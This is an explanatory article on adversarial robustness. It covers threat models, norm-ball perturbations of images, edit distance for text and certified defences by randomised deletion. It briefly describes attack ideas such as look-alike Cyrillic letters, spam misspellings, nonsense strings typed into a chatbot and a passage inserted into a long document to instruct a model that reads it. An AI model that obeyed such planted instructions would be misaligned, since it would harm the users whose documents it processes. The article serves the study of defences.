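# Measuring small changes in text and defining threat models for language-model robustness

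## Threat models and norm-bounded changes to images

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to behave correctly on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. The subject took its present shape in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to see could make a neural network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Most of the research that followed dealt with image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, and researchers soon settled on a numerical definition of a small change. Language models also fail on inputs that people design to make them fail, and those who study them have adopted the vocabulary of the image work, including some terms that have no obvious meaning for a sentence.

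### What a robustness claim has to contain

Calling a model robust means little without specifying which attacks it should resist. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The limits on what the attacker may do define the allowed set, meaning all the inputs the attacker may submit. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an unrestricted attacker could tamper with the model's weights or turn the picture into a picture of something else. If a developer claims resistance to every change up to a certain size, a researcher who fools the model with a larger change has learned something useful about the model but has not refuted the claim.

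An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) deliberately uses this broad definition, which requires neither a starting input nor a small change. Much of the literature reserves the term for slightly altered copies of inputs that the model had handled correctly. The attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error matters. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, and has no use for the detector flagging a harmless program as malicious.

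Threat models usually distinguish attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and every detail of the defence, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which requires a system to stay secure even if the enemy knows its whole design except for a key that the owner can easily replace. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a slightly lower minimum, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it.

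Evaluations often report two scores. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack produces the outcome it seeks. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model gives the right answer on every member of the allowed set. Robust accuracy covers all possible attacks, while a success rate covers only the attacks that evaluators ran, and the gap between them can be very large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, examined defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Their three new attacks succeeded on 100 percent of the images. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and Carlini and colleagues consider a test without one to be of very limited use. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that proved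 weaker under such scrutiny than their inventors had reported.

Random testing cannot replace testing against an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has a more than 99.9 percent chance of passing a million of them. Someone who looks for the failure on purpose may still find it quickly.

### Pictures and text as numbers

A colour picture is already a list of numbers, with three for every pixel giving the strength of red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Two pictures of the same size are then two points in a space with one dimension per value. Values that are close as numbers, such as 200 and 201, are also close in brightness.

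Text reaches a model differently from an image. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each token with its position in that vocabulary. For each position, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and does all its later computation on these vectors. The positions themselves are arbitrary. Tokens 200 and 201 may be unrelated, and no token lies halfway between them. In their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) treat this discreteness as a distinctive feature of adversarial work on language. A person who types a message chooses tokens and cannot set the vectors directly.

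For pictures, then, distance is easy to define. A distance is a metric if it satisfies four conditions, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists. It is never negative; it is zero only between identical items; it is the same in both directions; and the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, a condition known as the triangle inequality. The image literature takes its distances from norms, which measure the size of a vector, in this case the difference v between the altered picture and the original. The general formula is

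‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and three versions are in wide use:

- L2 (p = 2) is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any single value.
- L0 is the number of values that differ, whatever the size of the differences. Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so that a change to any of a pixel's three colours counts once.

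L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change would double a norm but leaves the L0 count the same. It is still a metric, and the survey just mentioned is wrong that it violates the triangle inequality. Wherever A and C differ, B must differ from at least one of them, so the count for A and C cannot exceed the sum of the counts for A and B and for B and C. Edit distance, the most common measure of change for text, is related to L0.

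### The standard case

A norm ball is the set of all inputs whose numerical difference from a starting input is at most a fixed size, written epsilon. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If an attacker can move each value up or down by at most eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, about 3 percent of the range, the possible pictures form an L-infinity ball with epsilon equal to 8/255.

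The attacker may alter every value at once, so the L0 change can be as large as the picture allows. The L2 change is greatest when every value moves by the full amount:

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2

An attacker with an L2 budget of 12.2 and no other restriction could turn a square of seven by seven pixels from black to white. That changes 147 values by 1 each, for an L2 distance of √147, or about 12.1. Anyone would notice the white square, while a change of 0.03 to every value in the picture is hard to see. The two altered pictures are almost equally far from the original in L2, but their L-infinity distances from it are 1 and 0.03.

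The L2 figure also depends on resolution. For the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, the same limit on each value allows an L2 change of only about 1.7. *Security Matters* (2018) gives this as a reason experimenters often prefer L-infinity, which does not grow with the number of pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark most researchers use, sets epsilon at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so the limit in the worked case is twice the benchmark's limit for ImageNet photographs.

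If each value must be a whole number from 0 to 255, it has at most 17 possible settings inside the ball, which then holds up to 17 to the power of 150,528 pictures. That number has about 185,000 digits, so no one can check the pictures one by one. But checking whether a given picture is in the ball takes only one subtraction per value, and two laboratories will always get the same answer.

### What the ball stands for, and what it made possible

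The bound 8/255 stands in for a judgement that the altered picture still shows what the original showed. Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds chosen so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball, the set of pictures within the bound. Gilmer and colleagues describe the ball as a way to extend labels. A person labels one picture, and the experimenter applies that label to every picture close by without asking the person again. Any automatic test needs some such rule, since the attacker's picture is new and has no label of its own.

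With that assumption in place, the whole problem fits in one line. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is a picture, y its label, θ the model's weights, S the set of permitted changes and L the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's task, to find the worst permitted change δ. The outer minimum is the defender's, to find weights for which even the worst change does little harm on average (E denotes the average over the data). Training on the attacker's results, known as adversarial training, follows directly from the formula.

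Gradient search works on the inner problem because pixel values vary smoothly. In projected gradient descent, the attacker starts from a random point in the ball, then repeatedly computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves every value a small step in that direction, and pulls back any value that has changed by more than epsilon. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this to suggest that other methods using gradients would not do much better. This evidence is experimental, and they concede that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

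Fixing the set of allowed changes also makes it possible to prove robustness. A certificate is a proof that a model's decision stays the same over a whole allowed set, and the certified radius is the size of that set. Certificates give a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, often a very pessimistic one, while attacks give an upper bound because each success reveals a failure. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy for norm balls is NP-hard (in practice, intractable at scale), even for networks with a single layer.

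The greatest benefit of a shared allowed set may have been comparable scores. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack, though this figure is not strictly comparable with later ones because it comes from a different set of attacks. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, which runs a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack on every entry, had a top score of about 66.6 percent in early 2021. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 74 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a top score of 75.28 percent and an average of 53.44 percent. Because the later scores all measure robustness to the same allowed set, they show how slow progress has been.

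### A rough proxy even for images

The norm ball leaves out some changes that people barely notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. A viewer would hardly notice, but the shift changes pixel values at the edges in the scene, so for most pictures the change is large in any of the norms. They also reproduce a set of pictures by Wang and Bovik that are all the same L2 distance from one original, though some look far more altered than others. Raising epsilon does not help, because a larger ball also includes obviously different pictures. How noticeable a change is also depends on how long a person looks and whether they have a reason to search for differences. Carlini and Wagner had already acknowledged in 2016 that no distance matches human perception perfectly.

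Conversely, a change inside the ball can make the original label wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had altered, within 8/255, to fool their best model. They estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10 percent of attacked pictures, and that people therefore score only about 90 percent on the test. The human study was small, so the exact share is uncertain, but their extrapolation of how robust accuracy grows with model size and data also levels off near 90 percent. If they are right, some of what the benchmark records as machine error comes from labels that no longer fit the altered pictures. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detection programs catch AutoAttack's 8/255 pictures almost every time. This result concerns software, not human viewers, but it weakens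 the idea that an attacker who stays inside the ball will go unnoticed.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues without keeping their changes inside the ball. The model classifies handwritten digits, and no one had then broken it within its stated limit of 0.3 in L-infinity. Their attack altered only the background, leaving the digit legible, and reduced the model's accuracy to zero. In a second attack, they drew a straight line at a random angle across the image, with no access to the model's weights or training data, and the median number of attempts before an error was six. Gilmer and colleagues expected these results, which do not break the defence under the rule of Carlini and colleagues because it made no claim about such changes. But a ball wide enough to contain the altered images would also contain images of other digits, so no epsilon covers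 such changes and still preserves the label.

Their main objection concerns security more than perception. As of July 2018, they had looked for but not found a compelling example of a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the attack would have to be indistinguishable from an ordinary input. Papers most often cite a stop sign subtly altered to mislead a self-driving car, but an attacker can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning. To defeat a number-plate camera, an attacker can coat the plate with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph. Subtlety can help an attacker escape blame or continue for longer, but someone who cannot manage a subtle attack will usually settle for a crude one.

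In the crudest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier, because adversarial training tends to raise the error rate on unaltered pictures. In Bunzel's figures, the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models still average only 87.49 percent accuracy on such pictures, 7.6 points below standard models of the same or a similar architecture. An attacker who submits unaltered test pictures to an average model from that list can expect an error about once in eight tries.

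Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the others about how much this matters. He thinks security depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them at will and carry them over to other models, and seldom on the number of errors. The simple gradient attack on an undefended classifier meets all of these conditions. The paper also reproduces a calculation of the trade-off for one defended model. To prefer that model to an undefended one, a developer would have to believe that attackers of the assumed type are present at least 7.1 percent of the time. Both positions can be right for different deployments, and a norm-ball score alone does not show which one applies.

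### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by their action space, the range of inputs available to them, instead of using a single norm ball. They ask whether the attacker must start from a given input and what a human observer must still see in the result. Most of their examples involve images or sound, with spam as the main exception, but each kind of attacker has a counterpart in text.

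- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input drawn from ordinary data and may make only changes that no person can detect. In text, someone could take a given customer review and replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical on screen.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker again receives an input, but may change it as visibly as necessary so long as the content survives. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright detector can crop the frame, since the viewers will put up with it. A spammer who has to get one particular message through a filter, in whatever wording, is in the same position.
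- Non-suspicious input: the attacker composes anything that a person would take for genuine. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a voicemail or television advertisement that triggers a voice assistant while sounding innocent to the people in the room. A textual case would be a fabricated job application that a recruiter finds plausible and that a screening program ranks far too high.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker composes anything that carries a certain payload. Everyday spam belongs here, because the sender wants some advertisement to arrive and does not care which words deliver it. Spammers have long misspelled the terms that filters look for, and Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built a filter to withstand that trick.
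- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything. A thief who holds up object after object to a stolen phone's face lock has this freedom, and so does a person who types strings of meaningless characters into a chatbot in the hope of a forbidden answer.

A norm ball is centred on a given input, so it can describe only attackers who start from one, and it describes even them poorly. Gilmer and colleagues consider the usual norm bound closest to a rule that the changed input must be indistinguishable from the original, and they had found no real use for that rule. In spam, malware and disguises, where attackers have been active for years, they make their inputs from scratch.

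### A necessary test

Researchers who use norm balls have mostly accepted these points and now make a narrower case for them. Carlini and colleagues call the norm ball highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. They add that success against norm-bounded changes does not imply success under those threat models. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". It is necessary because an attacker with more freedom can still choose to make only small changes, so a model that cannot withstand small changes cannot withstand that attacker either. Gilmer and colleagues use the same logic to detect faulty evaluations, in which a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker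 than against a weaker one.

The argument requires that every picture in the ball keep its label and that the ball lie inside the realistic attacker's allowed set. The work of Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures do not keep their labels. A drop in accuracy from 100 to 90 percent may therefore not reflect a flaw in the model, but the remaining gap between 90 percent and the current best of about 75 does. The second condition holds for an attacker who uploads an image file and controls each pixel. It is less clear that it holds for one who has to print a sign and leave it in front of a camera, because light and angle affect the pixel values the camera records.

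Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best methods for the norm-ball problem train on the ball directly, and that the resulting models do not seem to resist other kinds of change. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that a model is robust, though a poor score is strong evidence that it is not. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, also treat robustness within the ball as necessary but not sufficient. They value the ball chiefly because it let researchers compare methods numerically, and they find no bound for attacks on language models that allows similar comparisons.

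## Edit distance as a measure of change in text

Vladimir Levenshtein introduced edit distance in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals* (1965). It meets every condition for a metric, but it counts changed symbols, which is a poor guide to whether a reader should respond differently to the altered text. Decades later, in their 2018 survey, Belinkov and Glass wrote that for text it is "not clear how to measure the distance" between an original and its altered copy.

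### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Most work on language models calls this edit distance. However, *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (2022), a paper on coding theory, uses Levenshtein's name for a distance that counts only insertions and deletions. Under that definition, replacing a 5 with a 6 takes two steps instead of one, so anyone quoting a distance in a robustness claim should state which operations it covers.

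Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, showed how to find the smallest number without trying every route. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i symbols of string A and the first j symbols of string B. If one of these beginnings is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. In all other cases

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j−1) + c, D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 }

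where c is 0 if the i-th symbol of A is the same as the j-th symbol of B, and 1 if it differs. The three options are to match or substitute the last symbols, to delete the last symbol of A, and to insert the last symbol of B. A computer fills in a table from the top left, and each cell needs only the three neighbours above and to the left. For "form" and "from" the table is:

| | (empty) | f | r | o | m |
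|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 1 in row r, column r is the distance between "for" and "fr". The two r's match, so this distance is the same as the one between "fo" and "f", which is one deletion. The bottom right cell gives the distance between the full words, which is 2. The two edits can be deleting the "o" and inserting it again after the "r", or substituting both middle letters. The work grows with the product of the two lengths, so comparing two texts of 100 symbols means filling in 10,000 cells.

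Wagner and Fischer note that edit distance is a metric if every edit has a positive weight and the reverse edit has the same weight. Both conditions hold when every edit has weight 1. The distance is then the number of edits, which is never negative and is zero only if the strings are identical. A deletion undoes an insertion, and one substitution undoes another, so the distance is the same in both directions. The triangle inequality holds because the edits from A to B followed by those from B to C turn A into C, so the shortest sequence of edits from A to C cannot be longer. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls edit distance a proper metric for the same reasons.

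Some related measures lack these properties. Navarro, in *A Guided Tour to Approximate String Matching*, describes a distance that permits only insertions. One insertion turns "5" into "50", but "50" cannot be turned back into "5", so this distance is not a metric. It may still be a fair description of an attacker who can add to a document but not delete from it.

Edit distance also improves on L0, the number of positions that differ, which for text is usually called Hamming distance. Hamming distance applies only to strings of equal length, and a slight shift can make it large. The words "each" and "ache" differ at all four positions, but their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the first letter of "each" and inserting it at the end gives "ache". In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) reject norm balls for sequences partly because they exclude sequences that are only slightly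 out of alignment.

### Seven pairs

In the table below, the model has to follow an instruction, judge whether a review is favourable, or read a word. The last column shows whether the two texts have different correct responses. A word is any string of characters between spaces.

| First text | Second text | Distance in characters | Distance in words | Correct response differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
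| Take 5 mg | Take 50 mg | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Take 5 mg | Take five milligrams | 12 | 2 | no |
| Do not restart the pump | Do restart the pump | 4 | 1 | yes |
| Do not restart the pump | Don't restart the pump | 2 | 2 | no |
| A dull film | A fun film | 3 | 1 | yes |
| A dull film | It bored me | 11 | 3 | no |
| peace | peace, typed in look-alike Cyrillic letters | 5 | 1 | no |

Changing the right dose to a tenfold overdose takes one character edit, while writing the right dose out in full takes twelve. The two unfavourable reviews, each eleven characters long, are eleven edits apart, the maximum for their length, because no sequence of edits is shorter than replacing every character. Counting edits in words gives a worse measure, since all three changes that reverse the correct response then count as one edit, the minimum, while contracting "do not" to "don't" counts as two.

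A change of a few characters can alter a sentence's meaning more than a change of many. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) lists ways of spoiling Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" takes four character edits and alters the meaning. The paper's example of a change with too large an edit distance, "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?", takes nine, but most readers could still recover the original.

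The Cyrillic row is a different sort of failure, since the texts look the same in most typefaces and only the stored codes differ. Look-alike letters and invisible characters (such as a zero-width space) are exceptions to the claim by Morris and colleagues that two different sequences of text, unlike two images, are never entirely indistinguishable. The claim does hold for ordinary typing. Edit distance counts each of these characters as one edit, as it does a visible misspelling. A filter can strip invisible characters or map look-alikes to a single form before the model reads the text, and for this attack that is probably a better defence than any limit on the number of edits.

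### Two errors that no radius removes

An edit-distance ball is the set of all strings within a chosen number of edits of a starting string. Researchers usually use it to approximate the set of texts that should get the same response, just as they use a norm ball to approximate the set of pictures that still show the same thing. But the ball contains texts whose correct response differs, so a model that changes its answer inside the ball may be right to do so. It also leaves out texts whose correct response is the same, so a model can pass every test inside the ball and still fail on an ordinary rewording.

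Changing the radius reduces one error only by increasing the other. Excluding "Take 50 mg" from the ball around "Take 5 mg" requires a radius of zero, which leaves only the original text. Including "Take five milligrams" requires a radius of 12. But the distance between two strings is never more than the length of the longer one, so a ball of radius 12 around "Take 5 mg" contains every text of 12 characters or fewer, including "Take nothing". Norm balls for images have both errors too, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that at the usual benchmark settings the first error, letting in inputs whose meaning has changed, affects only about a tenth of attacked pictures. For the dosage instruction, that error occurs at the smallest radius that allows any change.

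How serious the errors are depends on the task. If the model only has to decide whether a message is about medicine, "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" should get the same answer, so it does no harm for the ball to contain both. An edit can also preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" has this effect. An evaluator therefore has to decide for each task which texts share an answer, because the edit count alone doesn't determine this.

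A small edit can change the meaning of natural language because its words were not chosen to be far apart. In English, "not" is one letter from "now", and every whole number is one digit from others that mean something quite different. Levenshtein, by contrast, was working on error-correcting codes, in which sender and receiver agree beforehand on a list of permitted messages. If any two permitted messages are more than 2r edits apart, the receiver can correct up to r errors, because the damaged message is still closer to its original than to any other. Wagner and Fischer suggest a similar use, choosing the keywords of a programming language to be far apart so that a typing error does not turn one into another.

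### Characters, tokens and words

The definition does not specify what a symbol is. In text, symbols are usually characters, tokens or words, and a distance of 1 means something different for each.

A one-character typo can change several tokens. Suppose a tokeniser's vocabulary contains "delete" as one token but has no entry for "delte", so it splits the misspelling into pieces, perhaps "del" and "te". The typo is one character deletion, but in tokens it is a substitution plus an insertion, for a distance of 2. If the misspelling were split into four pieces, the distance would be 4. Conversely, a single token edit can replace a whole word. Changing "delete" to "preserve" takes five character edits but only one token edit if each word is one token.

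The ball of radius 1 in characters around "delete" includes "delte" but not "preserve", while the ball of radius 1 in tokens includes "preserve" but not "delte". A claim of robustness to one edit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the unit. Token distances also depend on the tokeniser, which differs between models, so the same pair of texts can be 2 apart for one model and 4 apart for another. A leaderboard with a fixed radius in tokens would give each model a slightly different test.

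Edit distance also depends on what counts as a character. The common encoding UTF-8 stores a Latin "a" as one byte and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it as two, so replacing one with the other is one edit in characters and two in bytes. An accented letter such as "é" may be stored as one code or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. Two copies of a text that differ only in this way are two character edits apart for each such letter, although they read the same. Converting both copies to a standard form first removes this difference but does not merge Latin and Cyrillic letters.

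Edits should presumably be counted in the unit the attacker works in. Huang and colleagues study malware detectors, where the raw sequence consists of bytes but attackers are more likely to alter whole machine instructions. Huang and colleagues' method lets the analyst group bytes into chunks and count edits to chunks. Someone typing into a chatbot works in characters, someone swapping synonyms in a review works in words, and an automatic attack that searches a model's vocabulary works in tokens. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, defines edit distance over tokens and gives typical limits of 1 to 10 edits, for typing errors and short insertions, but notes that this count does not reflect closeness of meaning.

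### A fixed radius and texts of different lengths

Ten token edits can turn any text of ten tokens or fewer into any other text of that size. At Maloyan's upper limit, the ball around a short command therefore contains every other short command. In a 10,000-word contract, ten edits change about a thousandth of the text, and a casual reader would probably miss them. But someone who chooses where to make the edits can still reverse ten clauses by deleting "not" from each.

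One remedy would be to let the radius grow with the text, say to 5 percent of its words. That would allow one edit in a 20-word sentence and 500 in the contract. An attacker could use all 500 to insert a single passage, long enough to give detailed instructions to whatever model reads the document. Such an insertion could have a very large effect even though it is a small percentage of the text.

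Edit distance divided by the length of the longer string is also not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. The distance between "ab" and "aba" is 1/3, as is the distance between "aba" and "ba". But "ab" and "ba" are two edits apart and have length 2, so their distance is 1, which is more than 1/3 + 1/3. The distances of small steps therefore can't be added up to bound the distance of a large one.

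An L-infinity limit avoids this problem for images. Text has no counterpart because tokens are discrete, so limits on edits can only restrict how many tokens change.

### How many texts the ball contains

Consider a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. An attacker who substitutes one token has 100 positions to choose from and 31,999 replacements for each:

100 × 31,999 = 3,199,900

or about 3.2 million texts. With two substitutions there are 4,950 pairs of positions, and each pair allows 31,999 × 31,999 combinations:

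4,950 × 31,999² ≈ 5.07 × 10¹²

which is over 5 trillion. At a thousand queries a second, testing all the single substitutions would take under an hour, and testing all the double ones about 160 years.

Inserting one token gives 3,231,900 more texts, and deleting one gives at most 100, so the ball of radius 1, including substitutions, holds about 6.4 million. At radius 2 the total is roughly 20 trillion. *Computable Bounds and Monte Carlo Estimates of the Expected Edit Distance* (2022) proves an upper bound on the number of strings of the same length within r edits. For the text length and vocabulary used here, the bound at r = 2 is about 5.17 trillion, close to the direct count of double substitutions. Exact sizes are harder to compute for larger distances, because different sequences of edits can lead to the same string. *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* notes that little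 is known about these sizes in general, even when only insertions and deletions count.

These numbers are far smaller than the 185,000-digit count for the image ball, but they grow by a factor of millions with each extra edit. Huang and colleagues calculate that a brute-force check of a 128-byte radius around a program file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries. Brute-force checking is practical at radius 1 but rarely beyond it, so researchers look for proofs that cover a whole ball at once. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives such proofs for 38.80 percent of news items at distance 1 and 13.93 percent at distance 2.

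The count also doesn't show how much the texts in the ball differ in meaning. Most of the 31,999 replacements for a given token produce nonsense, such as "Take 5 harbour", while a few preserve the meaning and a few reverse it. With images, an experimenter can at least say what label a nearby picture should have, but a large part of the text ball has no agreed correct response. A test that gives every text in the ball the original label therefore requires the model to respond to nonsense as if it were the original text. That is a sensible requirement for some products, but it is different from requiring the model to ignore changes that don't matter.

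### Typing errors and text recognition

Edit distance works well for the task Navarro describes, working out what someone meant to type, where the distance between two strings should be small when one is likely to be an erroneous variant of the other. Navarro cites a 1964 finding that 80 percent of misspellings can be corrected with a single insertion, deletion, substitution or swap of two neighbouring letters. He also reports error rates of 1 to 3.2 percent for typing and 7 to 16 percent for text recognised by computer from scanned pages. In one experiment, Dutch people typing Dutch surnames made errors in 38 percent of cases.

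With such figures, evaluators can answer two of the questions that an attacker's ball leaves open. They can set the radius from measured error rates and naturally let it grow with length, because longer texts contain more errors. If two words in a hundred contain an error, a message of 100 words will have about two and a report of 10,000 words about 200. These errors are also scattered, so a 500-word insertion is not a plausible typing error. This makes edit distance a reasonable basis for tests with typing errors, which researchers still run on current models.

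Edit distance measures errors better when the weight of each edit reflects how likely the error is. Plain Levenshtein distance counts typing "form" instead of "from" as two edits, although swapping neighbouring letters is one slip. A common variant, Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts it as one. Wagner and Fischer suggest making the weights depend on the letters involved, because on an ordinary keyboard "A" is far more likely to be mistyped as "S" than as "Y". For text recognition, substitutions between similar shapes, such as the letter "l" and the digit "1", would have low weights.

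Edit distance also suits some deliberate attacks. Morris and colleagues consider a maximum edit distance useful when the attacker is willing to introduce misspellings. A spammer who writes "fr3e m0ney" relies on readers to restore the words, and a few edits per word is roughly what readers will tolerate. For malware, Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance approximates the attacker's effort, because attacks that make one small change at a time, keeping the program working after each, need roughly as many steps as there are edits.

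Even for honest mistakes, edit distance is an imperfect measure, because it works only when the reader can recover the original text. Ordinary words are redundant enough that "restrat the pump" almost certainly means "restart the pump". Numbers lack this redundancy, so if a nurse types "50" for "5", a typical one-key error, a model that answers as if she had typed "5" is guessing.

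## Guarantees against a bounded number of edits

An edit-distance ball only roughly captures which texts share a meaning, but it is defined exactly enough to support proofs. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that the classifier gives the same answer to every text in the ball. This guarantee, called a certificate, also covers attacks developed later, as long as they stay within the ball.

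Checking every possible edited text is rarely practical beyond one edit, so most certificates for text use randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification. For images, the defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the majority vote. Adding a little noise to a word makes no sense, so RS-Del, the method Huang and colleagues used in their work on malware detectors, deletes symbols at random instead.

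### Voting on shortened copies

The method works with any classifier, called the base classifier. The defender makes many copies of the input and deletes each token in each copy independently with probability p. The base classifier labels each shortened copy, and the defender returns the most common label. The winning label's score, μ, is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a randomly shortened copy.

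Suppose p is 0.9 and the input is a spam message of 100 words. Each copy keeps about ten of them. If the base classifier labels 95 percent of these copies as spam, μ is 0.95. An attacker who replaces one word changes only the copies that keep the word in that position, about one in ten.

Computing μ exactly would mean going through all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of deleting words from the message, so the defender samples copies and calculates a lower limit on μ, usually at 95 percent confidence. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, that limit is 0.997. At this confidence level, a certificate has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The defender doesn't need the classifier's weights. However, classifiers trained on whole texts tend to do badly on fragments, so Huang and colleagues train theirs on randomly shortened inputs.

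### How far the vote can move

Suppose first that the attacker replaces r tokens. The probability that random deletion removes all r of them is p^r, and the copy is then identical to one made from the original text. In the remaining cases, a share of 1 − p^r, at least one of the attacker's tokens survives. The proof allows for the worst here: every such copy voted for the winning label before the attack, and every one votes against it afterwards. The winning label's score after the attack is therefore at least

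μ − (1 − p^r) = μ − 1 + p^r

If the attacker inserts r tokens, deletion removes all of them with probability p^r, leaving a random shortening of the original, so the score is at least p^r × μ. If the attacker deletes r tokens, the copies of the altered text are distributed like the copies of the original that lost those same tokens. Such copies make up a share p^r of the original's copies, and those among them that vote for the winner make up a share of at least μ − 1 + p^r, so the score is at least (μ − 1 + p^r)/p^r. Both bounds are at least as high as the substitution bound, μ − 1 + p^r. Huang and colleagues prove that this bound also holds for mixtures of edits, so a method that only deletes tokens can give guarantees against any r edits, including insertions and substitutions.

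With two labels, the winner keeps its majority as long as its score stays at 0.5 or above. Solving μ − 1 + p^r ≥ 0.5 for r gives the certified radius:

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down

For μ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the formula gives 5.67, so the radius is 5. After five edits the score is at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.590 = 0.540, and after six this lower bound drops to 0.481. For the same μ and p = 0.5, the formula gives 0.86, so the radius is 0. When the model receives half of each text, the guarantee does not cover even one edit, because the changed word remains in half of the copies.

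The deletion rate also limits the radius, because p^r must be at least 0.5 even if every copy votes the same way. The table compares this limit with the median radius that Huang and colleagues report for a malware detector on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. The base classifier, MalConv, is a convolutional network that reads a program's raw bytes. Without smoothing, its accuracy is 98.9 percent.

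| Deletion rate p | Share of the file in each copy | Largest possible radius | Median radius (bytes) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 0.97 | 3% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The median radii are at or just below the maximum, so the vote was nearly unanimous for at least half of the files. A larger radius would have required deleting more of each file, and accuracy drops sharply once the model sees only a thousandth of it.

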